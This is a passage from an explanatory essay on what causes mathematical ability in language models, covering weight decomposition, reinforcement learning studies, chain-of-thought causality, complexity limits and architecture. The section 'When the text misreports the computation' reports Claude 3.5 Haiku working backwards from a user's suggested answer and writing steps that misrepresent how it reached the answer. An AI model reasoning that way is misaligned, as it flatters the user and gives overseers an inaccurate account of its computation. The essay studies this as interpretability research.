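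*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces must add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The model's output must also stay about the same when any combination of the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need is removed. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal most disrupts the output.

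This last requirement helps with the problem of backups, because the search can remove a piece and its backup together. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that heads, like single weights, aren't always the natural units.

To test their understanding, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model's weights by hand, and the edits changed how it predicts emotions as they intended. Their two detailed case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, not arithmetic.

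In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that a weight matrix generally has many decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. Their method narrows the choice by tying each piece to a feature of the model's activations. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output, which makes the method practical for larger models.

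They tested the new method on single matrices from models as large as Qwen3-8B. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model was given four texts that activated one piece of the matrix and one text that activated a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with pieces from the new method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. In GPT-2 small, the new method also recovered known parts of the mechanism that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

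Arithmetic would be a good next test because researchers already have a detailed hypothesis to compare with the result. Someone could decompose the MLP in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which contains the 28 neurons involved in addition, without building any information about numbers into the training procedure. If some of the pieces read the positions of two numbers on a circle and wrote the position of their sum, and removing them ruined addition but not counting or copying, the case that particular parameters carry this ability would be much stronger.

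## What reinforcement learning changes and what written reasoning causes

Removing weights shows which ones a model needs. Researchers can also compare a model before and after training that improves its mathematics, and look for what caused the improvement. Many of these comparisons use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely.

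In GRPO, the most common version, solution $i$ has a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the procedure weights its tokens by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, each of those gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that are furthest beyond it.

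### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to know how small a change could produce the improvement. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes every original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W$ and describe the two directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

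As a toy case, let $W$ have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that $U$ and $V$ have no effect and $\Sigma$ equals $W$. If the single random matrix has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and training sets $v$ to 0.1, the new matrix has rows (3.3, 0.6) and (−0.1, 1.1). One trained number has changed all four weights. In a model with 13 trained numbers, those numbers likewise control small changes to weights in every layer, so nobody could find the improvement by looking for 13 altered weights.

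Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The researchers think this is because a model in supervised training has to absorb every detail of a solution, including its wording, while a reward carries at most one bit, indicating only whether the answer was right. They haven't tested this directly, and they add that supervised training might behave differently if the solutions were the model's own.

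A second setup used harder training problems and more tests. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study.

| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva (university problems) | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
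| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

The same untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in one setup and 88.2% in the other. That 12-point gap is nearly as large as the 15-point gain from training 13 numbers, so much of the gain could come from better answer formats or longer solutions rather than better mathematics. The gains on harder tests are more impressive but uneven. Training the 13 numbers recovers two thirds of the average gain from full training, but only about a tenth of the gain on Minerva.

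Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for example by making solutions longer. The 26 trained bytes hold about as much information as 26 letters of plain text, which is very little room for a method of solving word problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in its original training.

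The 13 numbers are a difference-maker but not a causal basis. With everything else fixed, they raise the model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. But if we set them to zero, the model still gets 76%, so by the earlier measure of necessity they account for only 16% of its ability on GSM8K. The model uses its other 7.6 billion parameters to parse the problem, choose the operations and do the arithmetic.

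The numbers aren't unique either, since training all the parameters produces much the same scores by changing the weights in a different way.

### Moving the change to another model

A component that also improves a second model is a stronger candidate for part of the basis of mathematical ability. In *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Li and Wang (2026) froze a model, added one narrow attention head and one narrow MLP to each layer, and trained only these additions with reinforcement learning. They then inserted the additions into a related model without training that model further.

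Additions trained in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 from 4.6% to 22.6%, so they can work outside the model they were trained in. What they transfer may not be mathematical skill, however. Moving additions between two 7-billion-parameter models raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on MATH500, 11 on humanities questions and 15 on school science questions. A general habit, such as finishing an answer in the expected form, would explain this pattern better than a mathematical skill would. The experiment has no control for that habit, but training a second set of additions on answer format alone would be an easy way to add one.

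### How training changes the text

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) write solutions, and checked at each position whether the trained version ranked a different token first. In four pairs of models, it did so at about 1 to 4% of positions. Where the two versions differed, the base model ranked the trained version's first choice a little below second on average. That choice fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

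Akgül and colleagues next had a base model write solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's most likely token wherever the two differed. Accuracy exactly matched the trained model's. This match was guaranteed, although they present it as causal evidence. Both models always output their most likely token, so the replacements reproduced the text the trained model would have written by itself.

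Two other conditions could have failed. As a control, the researchers inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead of the trained model's choices, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. Merely disturbing the solution doesn't help. In the more informative test, they chose the positions without consulting the trained model, by using the base model's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

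where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when one token dominates. It is about 0.27 for the earlier example in which "95" has a probability of 93.6%, and 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token wherever the entropy exceeded 1.2. This left some disagreements uncorrected, so a match was no longer guaranteed. Accuracy equalled the trained model's in one pair, came close in another and rose substantially in the other two, with changes to between 1.2 and 8.3% of tokens.

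The base model's uncertainty therefore shows roughly where training matters, but not which token to choose there, because the trained model still supplied those tokens.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the guaranteed match in a different way. Where the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base got 10.0% right and its trained version got 19.3%. The mixture got 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain with about 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

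Changes at 4% can fairly be called "sparse", but solutions are long. In 38 successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the trained model changed the text about 240 times per solution. Each change also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the mixture's solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's. Three quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording, and the study doesn't show how many of these mattered.

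### Adding ability or drawing it out

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already has, and that it doesn't teach new ones. The main evidence for this view comes from repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

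A base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while a trained version solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained version would average 45% and the base model 5.5%. If a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model would average 96% and the trained version 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal on every mathematics test they tried. Trained models did better with a few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Lucky answers don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correctly answered solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger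 model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

The trained model's choices can be useful even when it only ties the base model at 256 attempts. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues' base and trained models both solved about 61% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, while the mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Training had made the solutions much more alike. Among 16 solutions, the trained model had 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model, and the mixture kept more of that variety than the trained model did.

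Much of the evidence on the other side concerns combining skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one to the result of the other. Qu's own version uses five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 36590 into 65903 and then 95903. Qu gave small models different amounts of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B on new problems of two to four operations.

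| Supervised training | One attempt, before and after reinforcement learning | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Also 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Also 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the first row, the model performs each operation perfectly but never combines them, so no solution earns a reward. Gemma-3-1B also failed all the test problems after the same supervised training, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.6%. It had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. In the second row, reinforcement learning more than doubles the share of problems the model can solve in 64 attempts, so it seems to do more than rearrange what the model could already do.

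Other studies mostly fit this pattern. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but it did not help if the model had seen no chains at all. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three, where a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and the model succeeded with expressions whose shapes were new to it. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models became good at separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

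Cai and colleagues report the clearest improvement when models get many attempts at each problem. Averaged over five models, their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But in each of its three rounds, the method first trains the model on solutions that a teacher wrote for about 20 hard problems. A little outside help can therefore increase the share of problems a model solves, but it remains unclear whether reinforcement learning alone could have done the same.

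Part of the disagreement comes from treating "already there" as a yes-or-no matter rather than a question of how likely a solution is. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every proof that fits in a model's output is already there in a sense, even for the imaginary program that draws tokens at random. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. It succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record a failure. If training raises the accuracy of each decision to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. Training has then only strengthened existing preferences, as Akgül and colleagues describe, but the model can solve a problem that was practically out of reach. With some 240 changes per solution, real cases could well be like this.

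Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability only if it reliably succeeds when it tries. By that definition, reinforcement learning would add a capability. Yue and colleagues could accept this and still be right that the training produced no new kind of reasoning step. Qu's view, that the effect depends on what the base model can already do, seems the most defensible. None of these experiments compared the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026 with their base models, and results from models with at most 32 billion parameters may not apply to the models that proved those conjectures.

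Qu's data also show that testing a component skill only in isolation can miss it. Some models were trained on the second operation only inside combined examples. After 300 of these, they almost never performed the operation correctly when asked for it alone, yet they used it in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success to between 17% and 40%.

### Whether the written steps cause the answer

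Most of these gains appear in long written solutions, so the text itself helps cause the final answer. The model's later computation depends on each earlier token in the same way whether the model or a person wrote it. Random sampling early in a solution can affect the answer only through the tokens it selects. But a model may also work out the answer directly from the problem, with its written steps making little difference, so experiments have to distinguish between these two possibilities.

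Take a theatre that sells 36 tickets on Friday and 59 on Saturday, at \$8 each. A model writes "36 + 59 = 95", then "95 × 8 = 760". The experimenter changes 95 to 85 in both places and lets the model continue from "85 × 8 =". In the notation for interventions, the effect of the first step on the answer is

$$P(760 \mid do(\text{step}=95)) - P(760 \mid do(\text{step}=85)).$$

If the model now answers 680, it is using the written number. If it still answers 760, the written number may not have affected the answer, or the model may have corrected the mistake by recalculating. Recalculating would hide the written number's effect, much as backup components hide the effect of removing an attention head. Deleting the step has the same weakness, since the model can write it again.

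An edit can also produce text that the model would never have written, just as an ablation can produce an activation outside its normal range. Resampling avoids this problem. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model generate the rest of a solution many times, starting just before a chosen sentence. They kept the versions in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those the model reached when the original sentence stayed. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the final answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

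One of the problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five digits takes four bits but the leading zero of the first 6 (0110) doesn't count. The model was on course to answer 20, which includes that zero, until it proposed converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. The model may still need its calculations, even though the sentences containing them had a small effect. Once the plan is fixed, a resampled solution will usually contain the same calculation in some form, so the method measures how replaceable a sentence is as well as how much it matters.

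In another test, Bogdan and colleagues removed a sentence from the rest of the computation by stopping later tokens from attending to it, and observed which later sentences changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of single words by forcing a model to write them. Their trained model began every solution with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The trained model also wrote "Wait", a word that suggests checking, 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the base model was forced to write "Wait" after certain formulas, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Under a different insertion rule, all 282 solutions with six or more forced insertions were wrong. A word's frequency in good solutions therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect, which depends on whether there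 is anything to check at that point.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the written steps are verifiable or affect the answer, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures both properties and reaches this conclusion. It tests whether reasoning is verifiable by having a second model predict the answer from it, once with the question and once without. If the two predictions differ, the reasoning alone didn't clearly indicate an answer.

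### When the text misreports the computation

Written steps can cause an answer without describing how the model got it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, which agreed with the answer they had given it.

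The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4, using the multiplication by 5 that was still to come, to get the 0.8 it needed. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so the correct result is 3. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which the model could calculate, the graph matched the written steps.

In the cosine case, the written 0.8 may still have helped cause the final 4, so changing it to 0.7 might well have changed the answer. An editing experiment would then show that the step affects the answer, but not that the step misrepresents where its number came from. To detect that, an experimenter has to intervene earlier, for example by changing the suggested answer from 4 to 3 and checking whether the written cosine changes too. It shouldn't, because the value of a cosine doesn't depend on the suggested answer.

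Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 is a different case. Claude gave the account after it had answered 95, so the account could not have caused the answer.

### The model, its text and its tools

If the written text is among the causes of an answer, the causal basis of a mathematical ability might include more than the model. The same question arises for a person who can multiply long numbers only on paper. We normally say that the ability is hers, because she decides what to write and can do it with any sheet of paper. Harding and Sharadin's definition gives the same result for written reasoning, because permission to write is a background condition and the parameters and architecture produce every step. The text is part of how the model exercises the ability, and the ability's lasting causal basis is still inside the model. A prompt that already contains half the solution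 is different, since someone else has done part of the reasoning.

Qu proposes measuring that share by giving the model the first $t$ steps of a correct solution and recording how often it finishes correctly. If $H(t)$ is that rate, the gap $H(t)-H(0)$ measures how much the supplied steps contribute. A large gap after one step would suggest that the model can do the calculations but can't find the plan.

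With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced at least one right answer for 30% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 17%. Reaching 30% requires a person or program outside the model to recognise the right answer, and that selection is part of what causes the success. Saying that the model "can solve" 30% of the problems is therefore a claim about the model combined with a perfect checker.

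Tools take over more of the work. When Phi-2 wrote programs for the altered GSM8K problems, it translated the story into code and the computer that ran the code did the arithmetic, so Phi-2's weights don't explain how the arithmetic was done. In the 2026 proofs, Lean could reject a faulty step and the model could try again, so any rejection was one of the causes of the final proof. Without Lean, the same parameters might have produced a proof with a gap in it. The ability to produce correct proofs under those conditions therefore depends partly on the proof checker, whereas the ability to answer "36 + 59 =" in a single token depends only on the model.

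## Architecture as a cause of mathematical ability

Researchers can alter a trained model's parameters, activations and text, but changing its architecture usually breaks it. The carry detector stopped working without ReLU, and algebra shows that no other parameters would have made it work, because a carry isn't a linear function of the digits. Nobody can do the same algebra for a large transformer, so one that breaks when its architecture is changed might only need new parameters.

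Researchers train models with different designs on the same data and compare them. Each model ends up with its own parameters, so the comparison reflects both what a design could compute with the best possible parameters and which parameters training finds.

Architecture alone does not enable a model to do arithmetic. A transformer's architecture is complete before training starts, when its parameters are random and its answers are no better than chance. The more interesting question is whether any particular architecture is necessary.

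### Calculating without attention

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models of several designs on synthetic tasks, including one named Mano. Mano problems use arithmetic modulo 23, with each operation written before its numbers, so "+ × 7 5 − 3 9" means (7 × 5) + (3 − 9), which is 29, or 6 modulo 23. The hardest problems have up to 16 operations, and the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

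Mamba2, one of the designs, keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates at each token, instead of using the usual attention to look back at every earlier token. With MLPs added, it was among the strongest designs on Mano in the first comparison, so this sort of arithmetic doesn't require a transformer.

Attention may matter more for other mathematics. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them for a birth year, given a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. Every Mamba2 model did worse than the transformers of the same size. Mamba2 models could plausibly also do worse on long word problems whose numbers are scattered over a page.

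### What one run through the layers can't compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single run performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the problem is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that this limits what a transformer can compute, whatever its parameters. The proofs assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under that assumption, every problem a transformer can solve in one run belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits in which the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length and each gate can take a majority vote.

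Suppose a text lists swaps among five books on a shelf. Working out the final order for lists of any length is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no transformer can solve this problem for every length in one run. The problem becomes easy for a transformer that can write down the order after each swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal generalise this. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens on an input of length $n$. Then

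$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n),$$

where the left side contains whatever a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side whatever it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. With only logarithmically many written tokens, a transformer stays within L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. With linearly many, it can follow any finite-state machine, a device that, like the bookshelf, moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. With polynomially many, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

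The left side of the formula assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual normalisation step, so it doesn't strictly apply to commercial models. The limits on the right don't require these adjustments, but several conclusions drawn from them depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | One run can't follow every finite-state machine | Apparently open |
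| L ≠ NL | Logarithmically many tokens aren't enough to decide whether one-way roads connect two towns | Apparently open |
| L ≠ P | The same for some problems about systems of linear equalities | Apparently open |
| No nearly quadratic algorithm parses every context-free language | Linearly many tokens aren't enough to parse them all | Apparently open |

Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that TC⁰ differs from NL and from P, but both assumptions follow from the first row because NL and P contain NC¹.

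AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so each assumption needed checking again. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, covers the refutation of a famous hypothesis about the difficulty of logic problems, but Merrill and Sabharwal don't list that hypothesis among their assumptions. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) includes a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with logarithmic memory, which doesn't settle whether L ≠ NL. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November separated two algebraic classes, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it gives no technique for separating the traditional ones.

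The last assumption has become somewhat safer. The best parsing algorithms that Merrill and Sabharwal cite take about $n^\omega$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Many experts had expected it to be 2, which would have made parsing possible in nearly quadratic time. A parser that takes fewer than about $n^{9/4}$ steps would now need a different method.

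Where these limits apply, they are the clearest case for attributing a failure to architecture, because no parameter values would solve the problem and so training can't find them. But the limits concern inputs of unlimited length and don't explain failures on short ones, or failures at ordinary arithmetic, since adding and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC⁰.

### A transformer that fails to learn multiplication

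Small transformers nevertheless fail at multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The 80,800 training examples each contained only the problem and its answer, with the digits running from right to left, as in multiplication on paper. The model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and training for more than four times as long didn't help. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better.

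The two-layer design got every test problem right, with no written working, when it was trained in another way. At first, each training example also contained the working, such as "48 + 360" for 12 × 34. Each round of training then removed eight more tokens of the working from the left, until only the problem and the answer remained.

To see what the first model lacked, write the two numbers' digits from the right as $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and $b_0, b_1, \dots$. The answer's digits $c_k$ come from running totals $\hat c_k$:

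$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10.$$

For 36 × 59, the running totals are 54, then 30 + 27 + 5 = 62, then 15 + 6 = 21, and finally 2. Writing their last digits from right to left gives 2124. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten of the sixteen products of digits, and the digits to its left depend on more.

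Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured which digits of the answer were affected. The middle digits depended on the earlier ones as they should in the successful model, but some of these dependencies were missing in the failed model. A simple linear readout also recovered the running totals much more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the failed model's.

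The successful model's attention weights suggest how it works. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the token being processed. Heads in the second layer then collect this information from the tokens that hold the products needed for the digit being computed. The model also represents digits on circles with periods such as 5 and 10, much as larger models do when they add.

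Attention weights alone wouldn't establish that missing running totals caused the failure. Bai and colleagues tested this diagnosis with another training run. They went back to examples without working, attached a small readout to two second-layer heads, and added a penalty whenever it misjudged the running total:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{running total}}.$$

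The answer doesn't pass through the readout, so it affects the model only by changing what training rewards.

| Design | Training | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Problems and answers | About 1% |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | Problems and answers | About 1% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Working included, then gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Problems and answers, with running totals as an extra target | 99% |

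The order in which the first model learned the digits fits the diagnosis. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. By then all the remaining error came from those four digits, yet it stopped falling. Training had settled on parameters that no small adjustment would improve, although much better ones existed.

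The two successful models also differ. The one with the extra target has a head that attends to all the required digits at once, as well as heads that pick out pairs. Models with the same design can therefore acquire the same ability through at least partly different mechanisms.

### Blaming the design or the training

The claim that "transformers can't multiply" is false for four-digit numbers if it means that no parameters would make the design work, since Bai and colleagues trained models that succeed. Their experiments do support the claim if it means that ordinary training doesn't find such parameters. In that sense, the failure results from the design and the training together. Changing the training while keeping the design fixed raises accuracy from 1% to 100%, so the training accounts for the difference in that comparison. Another design might still have succeeded under the training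 that failed.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that integer multiplication is difficult because numbers are written in a line and processed with a transformer. Wei instead places the products of the two numbers' binary digits in a grid. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, which gathers all the products into a single column and resolves the carries there. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network correctly multiplied every pair Wei tested, up to 4,096 digits. A transformer with 6,625 parameters and a Mamba model learned the single update perfectly on the same grid, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

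This is a fair demonstration that design can make the difference when the encoding and training stay fixed. It is weaker evidence about multiplication than it appears from the numbers, because the grid already contains every product of two digits, so the network only has to add and carry, and training supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step. Wei also tested numbers far longer than those in training, while Bai and colleagues kept to four digits. The two results are compatible, and neither identifies a sole cause of failure at multiplication.

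Other successes combine changes to training and architecture. Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. They reversed the digits of the answers, presented easier problems first and balanced the examples better, but they also added layers, so the gain can't be attributed to training alone.

### How digits enter the model

How a number is split into tokens is one design choice that an experimenter can change without retraining the model. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 8302 + 3516 into "830", "2", "351" and "6", and the answer, 11818, into "118" and "18", so the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the problem. Grouping from the right lines them up, with "8", "302", "3" and "516" in the problem and "11" and "818" in the answer.

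*Tokenization counts* (2024) forced the second grouping on a trained commercial model by inserting commas, as in "8,302". Accuracy with eight worked examples in the prompt rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. The parameters hadn't changed, so the model could already do most of the sums it had been getting wrong. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the grouping is a background condition, and the lower score understated the capability.

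Models that read single digits have to keep track of each digit's place. A transformer usually receives only each token's position in the text. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which add a vector that marks a digit's position within its number. Models trained on additions of up to 20 digits did better on longer ones with these vectors added to either of two general position encodings than with that encoding alone. The vectors make it easier to line up the digits of two numbers, but the model must still learn to add them.

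### Mixing neighbouring tokens

Newer components can help with arithmetic even if their designers didn't make them for numbers. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers give each token direct access to the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$, the four $w_i$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Attention could fetch the same information, but it would be using a mechanism for searching the whole text to reach a neighboring token. In small transformers, Canon layers added about 0.5% to the parameters and let the models handle Mano problems about 30% longer. They doubled the length for gated linear attention (GLA), a simpler relative of Mamba2.

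Allen-Zhu gave every design the same limited training and interprets such gaps as differences in how fast models learn, not in what they can eventually learn. If so, a component may make a model good at arithmetic after a given amount of training, even if models can also become good at it without that component.

The larger follow-up compared transformers with and without Canon layers in eight matched pairs, with the same data in the same order. In every pair, the Canon version had the higher average score on 13 general tests. At 8 billion parameters, it reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after about 28% fewer training tokens. The Canon version also used a reduced form of the standard position encoding, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. These tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, so the direct evidence about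 arithmetic comes from the small models.

The follow-up gives two more reasons to be cautious about crediting a component. In earlier models with 1.3 billion parameters and a tenth or less of the training data, most differences between designs could not be distinguished from noise, so finding no difference may only mean that an experiment was too small. One 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000, so few groups can afford a larger experiment.

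The second result compares Gated DeltaNet with GLA, which has a simpler memory. An improved版 of Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than an improved version of GLA, but with Canon layers in both, they were within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu suspects that the more elaborate memory had mostly been supplying information about neighbouring tokens. A component's contribution depends on what the rest of the design already does, just as an attention head's effect can depend on its backups.

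### Size, data and compute

Size is a design choice too, since the architecture fixes the number of layers and the width of the vectors. Larger models tend to score higher on nearly every kind of test, as the factor studies found, but their developers often give them more data as well. Even with the data fixed, a larger model uses more computation. The cost of training is roughly proportional to

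$$\text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

so nobody can change size while holding both data and compute constant. An experimenter has to choose which to hold fixed.

Allen-Zhu's transformers allow both comparisons. Compute in the table is the product of parameters in billions and tokens in trillions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.3 | 44.5% |
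| 1.3 billion, with Canon layers | 1 trillion | 1.3 | 47.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 2.6 | 45.5% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 | 53.2% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 8.0 | 60.6% |

Doubling the data for the smallest model raised the MMLU score by one point, while using slightly more compute to train a model with 3 billion parameters raised it by almost nine. Size therefore seems to have an effect that compute alone doesn't explain. However, the runs on 2 trillion tokens used different batch sizes and learning rates, and only some of MMLU is mathematics.

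In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, increasing the model's size from two layers to 12 did not help. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after training on arithmetic, and they count this as another failure of scale. Going from 1% to 95% is a large improvement, but it can't be attributed to size because the larger model came from a different study with different training.

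The limits on a single run apply to a transformer of any size, as long as that size doesn't grow with the problem. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a larger model may track the five books through more swaps, but some list of swaps will still be too long for it unless it can write down the order as it goes.

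## Finding the cause of a wrong answer

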